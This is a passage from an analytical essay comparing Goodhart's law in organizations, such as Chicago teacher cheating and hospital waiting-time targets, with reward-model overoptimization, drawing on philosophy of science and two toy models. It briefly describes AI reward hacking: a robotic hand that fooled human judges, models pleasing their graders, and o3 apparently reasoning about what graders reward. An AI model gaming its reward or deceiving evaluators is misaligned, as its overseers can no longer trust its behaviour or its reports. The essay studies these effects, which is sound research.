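Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in social and behavioral research published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over time, although statisticians had urged larger studies since 1962. Selection for methods that produce more publications could explain this, but so could scientists knowingly running small studies to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath think the truth is probably a mix and call the available evidence insufficient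 to settle the question.

Planning and selection can also work together. Researchers once posted six fake papers that cited their own work, to show how easily this would raise their Google Scholar scores. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that cheaters may invent such strategies, which then "propagate through their consequences". In that case, someone has to plan the strategy only once, and selection then spreads it.

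### What "dominant" could mean

A type of Goodhart effect could be dominant because it accounts for most of the gap between proxy and goal, involves most of the agents, or grows fastest as pressure rises. Which type is dominant in an organization can depend on which of these definitions is used.

In a hypothetical city, every teacher coaches students for the test, which inflates each class's score by 0.2 years of progress. Another 2 years are added to the scores of the 4% of classes whose teachers falsify answers. Cheating then adds 0.08 years to the city's average, and coaching makes up 71% of the total inflation. If the city raises the stakes, so that coaching adds 0.25 years and 8% of teachers cheat, coaching still makes up 61% of the inflation, but cheating accounts for 62% of the increase. Which mechanism is dominant therefore depends on whether a researcher is explaining the total inflation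 or the effect of the new policy.

The real evidence from Chicago shows a similar pattern. Jacob and Levitt found signs of serious cheating in only a small minority of classrooms. In early coverage of the research, the Chicago Reporter, a local news outlet, reported that evident cheating, then estimated at about 2% of classrooms from 1993 to 1999, explained no more than 10% of the rise in test scores. If half of that rise was real learning, cheating would make up at most 20% of the rest. Falsification did not dominate by share of the gap or share of agents, though it responded strongly to pressure.

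But deliberate manipulation includes more than falsification. If most teachers who coached knew that it taught their pupils nothing, intentional gaming could still have dominated in Chicago. Test scores can't show whether they knew, because sincere and cynical coaching produce the same pattern.

On Gao and colleagues' interpretation of their $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms, the extremal part of the gap for reward models overtakes the regressional part as optimization gets stronger, so neither has a fixed share. "Selection on error" is therefore accurate only if error includes the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. Even then, it leaves out padding, which a model picks up through learning rather than selection.

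In MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization gets stronger, regressional effects tend to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. Adversarial effects come last because only a powerful search finds strategies that manipulate the proxy. Reward models roughly fit this order, since the evidence of models deliberately pleasing their graders comes from much stronger models than those Gao and colleagues used.

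Organizations don't fit this order well. Teachers in Chicago cheated under fairly mild threats because people can plan before anyone puts pressure on them. A teacher can work out without years of reinforcement that changing students' answers raises scores. Higher stakes give people more reason to use an ability they already have, whereas training may have to build that ability in a model, or a habit of using it.

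### Detected cheats and controlled simulations

The contrast also looks sharper than it is because the two literatures use different kinds of examples. Writing about organizations often starts from scandals and detected cheating, so it overrepresents gaming that leaves evidence and underrepresents chance errors, which rarely make the news because nobody is to blame for them.

Research on reward models has had the opposite bias. A gold reward model makes overoptimization easy to measure, but it can't show when an answer would fool people. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. This fooled the human judges, and if their judgments had been the gold reward, the trick would have counted as a success.

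Studies that examine a whole population of organizations, instead of starting from known cheats, give a more mixed picture. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman examined all 155 hospital trusts in England after the government required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. Waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects that others had predicted.

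Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the English target led doctors to admit more patients and treat them more intensively. But they also found that the policy cut the waits it affected by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%, which they attribute to the shorter waits. A collection of gaming examples would probably include the extra admissions and omit the lower mortality.

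A similar target in New Zealand did lead to gaming, which varied between hospitals and over time. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* attributes the gaming to a policy design with no independent check on the figures, and argues that this design made gaming inevitable. Its evidence comes mainly from large urban hospitals. The difference from Kelman and Friedman's finding suggests that how much people manipulate a measure depends heavily on opportunity, so no single figure for the share of deliberate gaming will apply to organizations in general.

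The mechanisms therefore take mostly the same forms in organizations and reward models. Both domains have good examples of random error and of routes that bypass the goal. The one clear difference is extremal Goodhart, for which the organizational evidence is weak. That may be because few researchers have optimized an organization's measure step by step and recorded the true outcome each time, as Gao and colleagues did in simulation.

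The contrast holds up better as a claim about who or what finds the exploits. People in organizations often plan their gaming even under light pressure, while best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't plan at all. But this compares people with a sorting procedure and the weak language models of 2022, and the gap is narrowing as models learn to reason about their graders. It is also unclear whether planning causes most of the damage in organizations, since nobody has measured how much comes from deliberate gaming and how much from sincere people repeating whatever was rewarded.

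## Whether different mechanisms undercut a shared regularity

If organizations and reward models go wrong in different ways, evidence about one may tell us little about the other. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The mechanisms that dominate in organizations differ from those that dominate in reward models.
2. A regularity supports inference from one domain to another only if the same mechanism produces it in both.
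3. So evidence about schools and firms says little about reward models, and evidence about reward models says little about schools and firms.

The premise about dominance is only partly true, because the two domains differ more in who or what finds the exploits than in the forms the exploits take. The premise about inference has some common sense behind it. Suppose two clocks lose an hour a day, one because its battery is weak and the other because its gears are dirty. Knowing that the first runs slow gives no reason to expect the second to, and a new battery won't fix the second.

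### One pattern with two conditions

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for a single regularity, which they call proxy failure. They find it in monetary policy, schools, search engines, brains and bird courtship. Their opening example comes from Hanoi, where French colonial officials in 1902 tried to prevent plague by paying for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid for tails instead. People soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats to collect the bounty.

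John and colleagues argue that a pressure toward failure arises whenever two conditions hold. First, feedback depends on the proxy, so that a regulator rewards agents for scoring well or keeps those that do. Second, there are many ways to raise the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal. Bypassing the goal is often easier than achieving it, so a search for higher scores tends to find the bypasses, even if only the score guides it.

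Neither condition involves intention. A mother opossum can bear more young than she has teats, and a newborn that doesn't reach a teat dies. In 1920, a biologist reported 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. Speed in this race is a proxy for the quality of the young. Newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak one whose growth has gone into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly. The opossums don't do this deliberately, and John and colleagues cite machine learning as further evidence that proxies can fail without anyone gaming them on purpose.

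John and colleagues also relate the four Goodhart types to a single mechanism. In regressional and extremal Goodhart, a search moves to options where the proxy is a poor guide, but nothing else in the world changes. In causal and adversarial Goodhart, somebody changes the world. John and colleagues call these last two types "functionally equivalent" because they differ only in how the proxy gets optimized. But a critic who thinks the way the proxy gets optimized matters for inference will not accept this answer.

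John and colleagues claim that there is a pressure for proxies to diverge from their goals, which other forces can hold in check. Competition limits how bad a firm's internal targets can get, because a firm whose targets stray too far from profit may go bankrupt. A signal with a tight causal link to the goal may never diverge from it. Allowing for these exceptions makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test, because one can always attribute a proxy's continued success to some unseen counterforce. John and colleagues say that their hypothesis that proxy and goal are less likely to coincide in more complex systems still needs rigorous testing. They also found that formal models of proxy failure are specific to their fields, and that it is unclear how these models relate to each other.

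In one of the 20 commentaries published with the article, Pernu thought that its account wasn't general enough. If proxy failure needs no intention, Pernu argued, words like "goal" and "agent" are misleading, and it would be better to use the language of adaptive control, the engineering of controllers that adjust to changing conditions. What counts as a failure also depends on the point of view. An addict's life may be falling apart, but Pernu wrote that "from the perspective of the dopamine system there's a success". Similarly, a training run that raises the proxy reward while the answers get worse has succeeded by the only standard in its training objective.

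John and colleagues welcomed the proposal but thought it reintroduced the vocabulary of goals, since a controller's target state is itself a goal. They also rejected Pernu's suggestion that the larger system determines which goal counts. A market, for example, is a larger system than its customers and may grow by selling them addictive products, but the customers' own goals should arguably come first.

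John and colleagues used Pernu's statement that the target system "hacks the proxy" to explain what their original definition covered. That description fits a teacher, and perhaps a language model in training, but not best-of-$n$ sampling or awards for small schools, where a ranking selects the lucky answers or schools without changing them. Elsewhere in the article, though, agents can be entirely passive. How much the single regularity covers therefore depends partly on which definition one uses.

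Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) write in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, their response to the commentaries, that the commentaries confirmed that the various cases reflect one core phenomenon. This overstates the evidence. The commentators offered examples because they resembled the pattern, so the examples could hardly have counted against it. Several also didn't fit the original definition, and Braganza, John and colleagues had to introduce a category of "open" failure for proxies that were poor for reasons unrelated to their use as targets. A long list of cases that fit a pattern shows that the pattern is common, but not that evidence about one case bears on another.

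### Is Goodhart's law like jade?

When Garrabrant introduced the four types in 2017, he denied that Goodhart's law is a single phenomenon. Jaegwon Kim's work in the philosophy of mind offers a reason this might matter for inference.

Kim was writing about multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize one psychological kind. Pain, for example, might be one state in a mammal's brain and a different one in a computer. Many philosophers had concluded from this that psychology doesn't reduce to physics and is a science in its own right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes Kim as reversing this argument.

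Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, starts with the example of jade, which people once thought was one mineral. It turned out to be two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose that millions of samples of jade have all been green. This seems to be excellent evidence that jade is green. But if every sample turns out to have been jadeite, the evidence supports only the claim that jadeite is green. In Kim's terms, "jade is green" is not projectible, meaning that observing some samples of jade doesn't support the claim about the rest.

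If evidence about one part of such a mixed category automatically supported claims about the rest, it would support claims it has no bearing on. A green emerald, for example, is an instance of the claim that everything that is either an emerald or a ruby is green. If green emeralds confirmed that claim, they would also confirm that rubies are green.

Kim accepted some categories that can be split in two. Emeralds divide into African and non-African ones, and green African emeralds are still good evidence that the others are green, because emeralds from different continents are alike in the relevant respects. Kim thought pain is more like jade. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, this is because of how the human brain is wired, and we shouldn't expect the same of Martians with different wiring. There would be separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on, instead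 of one science of pain.

Applied to Goodhart's law, the worry is that "optimization pressure opens a gap between proxy and goal" is like "jade is green". Jade is two different minerals, so finding that samples of one are green doesn't show that the other is. Likewise, even many studies of schools would confirm the claim about optimization pressure only for schools, not for reward models.

But Kim's problem arises because all the samples were jadeite. If the records had contained plenty of both minerals, we would have two well-supported laws and no need to extend one to the other. Researchers have observed the gap in both domains, in Texas's test scores and in Gao and colleagues' rewards, so the claim that a gap opens doesn't rest on inference across domains. Other claims do have evidence mostly from one domain. For instance, researchers have traced the rise and fall of the goal step by step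 for reward models but not for organizations.

Organizations and reward models share most of their mechanisms. The awards to North Carolina's small schools and best-of-$n$ sampling have more in common with each other than either has with a falsified answer sheet. By Kim's standard, what we learn about chance error in school rankings should carry over to best-of-$n$ sampling, but what we learn about falsification in one school shouldn't carry over to another school that was merely lucky. So even if inference requires a shared mechanism, we may still learn a lot about reward models from evidence about organizations.

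### Money, fluids and interventions

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, defended the kind of generalization that Kim later attacked. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good, because people spend the money they value less and keep the rest. People can pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed checks. These payments have nothing of interest in common physically, and a physical description covering them all would be an enormous list of unrelated items. That physical variety does not affect whether Gresham's law is true. If economists recognized a separate kind of money for every physical form, their laws might have no exceptions, but they would have no generalizations left to state.

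In Fodor's view, the laws of economics and psychology have exceptions, which we explain by looking at the underlying mechanisms. Goodhart's law has exceptions too, and we can explain why the English waiting-time target saved lives only by looking at what the hospitals did.

Kim's argument has not settled the matter. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock argues against Kim's conclusion that multiple realizability disqualifies psychological kinds from science. The title of Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009) is a question Fodor asked while defending the special sciences against Kim.

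Fodor's example of Gresham's law gives limited support to the case for unity. Monetary systems differ physically, but the law holds in all of them because people choose which money to spend. Teachers and training algorithms don't have even that in common, because a training algorithm doesn't choose anything. Treating them together requires a reason to think this difference doesn't matter.

Physics has an example of such a reason. Above a critical temperature, a fluid no longer has separate liquid and gas forms. As the fluid warms toward that temperature, the difference in density between liquid and gas shrinks in proportion to the remaining temperature difference raised to a power of about 0.33, for fluids as different as neon and methane. Physicists call this universality, and they explain it by showing that close to the critical point only a few features, such as the number of spatial dimensions,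 affect the power, while the details of the molecules don't. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that we should account for a regularity shared by very different systems in this way, by showing that their differences are irrelevant to it. John and colleagues' list of examples doesn't do this for Goodhart's law, though their two conditions are a start.

Another philosopher, James Woodward, argues that a generalization can explain things if it still holds under some range of interventions on its variables, though not necessarily all. Goodhart's original remark was about relationships that fail this test. We can also apply the test to Goodhart's law itself by increasing the pressure and seeing whether the gap widens. Chicago did this in 1996 when it attached consequences to test scores, and cheating rose in low-scoring classrooms. Gao and colleagues did it by raising $n$, and the gap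 between proxy and gold reward grew.

Requiring the same mechanism before inferring from one domain to the other is therefore too strict. The requirement is also vague, because any two cases share a mechanism if one describes it loosely enough. A better rule is that a conclusion carries over if everything that particular conclusion depends on is the same in both domains.

### Two models with the same gap

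The following two models are invented for comparison and don't describe any real school or reward model.

The effort model is the simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in which workers can fake part of their score. Costs are quadratic, and the marginal cost of gaming rises four times as fast as that of real effort. Workers who earn $b$ for each unit of their score do $b$ units of real work and $b/4$ of gaming, so 0.8 of the gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal.

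In the selection model, nobody changes their behavior in response to the score. A regulator draws options, each scored by its goal value plus independent normal error, and keeps the one with the highest score. With a goal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the regressional formula gives the winner an expected goal value of 0.8 times its score.

The two shares agree because the models have the same form. Let $a_1$ be how readily the real part of the score responds to pressure and $a_2$ how readily the spurious part does. In the effort model these are one divided by how fast each kind of effort gets expensive (1 and 4), which gives 1 and 1/4. In the selection model they are the variances, again 1 and 1/4. In both models,

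$$\text{gain in goal} = s\,a_1 \qquad \text{gap} = s\,a_2 \qquad \text{real share} = \frac{a_1}{a_1+a_2}$$

where $s$ is the pressure. For workers, $s$ is the pay rate. For selection, it is how many standard deviations the winner's score lies above the mean, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The formulas match because selection easily finds more of whatever varies a lot among the options, just as workers readily do more of whatever is cheap.

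The best of 100 options has an expected score of 2.80 and an expected goal value of 2.24, a gap of 0.56. Workers with a pay rate of 2.24 produce the same three numbers, so nobody could tell from these averages alone whether the gap came from gaming or from luck.

The difference appears when the regulator tries to narrow the gap:

| Change | Real share, effort model | Real share, selection model |
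|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gaming costs twice as much | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Error variance is halved | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Doubling the cost of gaming in the effort model makes $a_2$ equal to 1/8, as does halving the error variance in the selection model, so each change raises the share to 8/9. Neither change has any effect in the other model, because random noise in the score doesn't change what a worker does at a given pay rate, and nobody is gaming in the selection model.

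A second test under the same conditions would also distinguish the two models. The selected option would get a new error, and its expected score would drop from 2.80 to 2.24. The workers would score 2.80 again, because they would game the second test as they gamed the first. Their score would fall only if the retest made gaming harder, as Chicago's guarded retest did.

This is a small version of what Batterman asks for. It shows that one feature of the outcome is the same whether a worker finds the spurious part of the score or a ranking selects for it. It also includes both of John and colleagues' conditions, since there is no gap if feedback doesn't depend on the proxy ($s = 0$) or if there is no way to raise the score without serving the goal ($a_2 = 0$).

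The result depends on quadratic costs and normal distributions, which make everything respond in proportion to the pressure. In both models the goal keeps rising however large $s$ gets, so neither can produce a decline like the one Gao and colleagues saw.

### What carries over from one domain to the other

The claim that Goodhart's law applies to both domains can mean that optimization pressure opens a gap between the proxy and the goal, that the gap grows in a certain way, or that certain interventions will narrow it. These claims depend on different things, so evidence for one may carry over between domains when evidence for another doesn't.

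The claim that a gap opens is the safest to carry over from one domain to another. It depends on two conditions, feedback on the proxy and a way around the goal, and both hold for schools, firms and reward models. Evidence from each domain supports the claim, and the paired models give a reason why how an exploit is found shouldn't matter. A developer who has read about Texas can therefore expect a gap in a reward model that has so far faced only light optimization, but can't infer its size. That depends on $a_1$ and $a_2$, which can't be estimated for a reward model from Texas's figures.

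This claim is useful even though everybody knows that measures are imperfect. A proxy that looks reliable on ordinary options can still be almost useless after very strict selection, so the claim matters to anyone who has checked only the ordinary options. Developers who can measure quality directly don't much need evidence from schools, because they can optimize the proxy and see what happens. Evidence from other domains is more useful, and may be the best warning available, when nobody can judge the results well, for example because a model's answers are too long or too technical for people to check.

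How the gap grows depends on details that the two domains don't share, so the shape of a curve in one is poor evidence about its shape in the other. For example, suppose that a worker can add 1 unit to the score by falsifying records, at a fixed cost of 1, and that no other gaming is possible. At a pay rate of 0.9 nobody falsifies, and the score is entirely real. At a rate of 1.1 everybody does, and the score jumps to 2.1, of which 1.1 is real. In best-of-$n$ sampling with normal error, by contrast, the gap widens smoothly as $n$ rises. Heavy-tailed error changes the shape again, as Maier and colleagues stress. Gao and colleagues' curve is thus no reason to expect that a school's true performance will peak at some level of pressure. The curve may not even hold for commercial language models, because, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, any inference to deployed systems is limited by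 the use of a gold model in place of people.

Remedies carry over only if they act on something that both domains share. Reducing pressure carries over because $s$ appears in both models. A lower bonus and a smaller $n$ both narrow the gap, though in these models they also reduce the gain in the goal. Other remedies depend on how the agent finds the exploit. Keeping a measure secret can stop a teacher from planning around it, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the language model learns to exploit the reward model without ever seeing inside it. Penalties deter people who foresee them, but the labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation didn't plan, and even heavy penalties didn't stop careless methods from spreading. Collecting more data reduces chance error in both school rankings and reward models, but it won't stop anybody from altering answer sheets. A regulator therefore has to find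 out which mechanism is at work before borrowing a remedy, and the answer can change over time. If language models increasingly reason about what their graders will reward, as the late version of o3 seems to have done, guarded tests and surprise retests by a different examiner will become more relevant than they were for the models of 2022.
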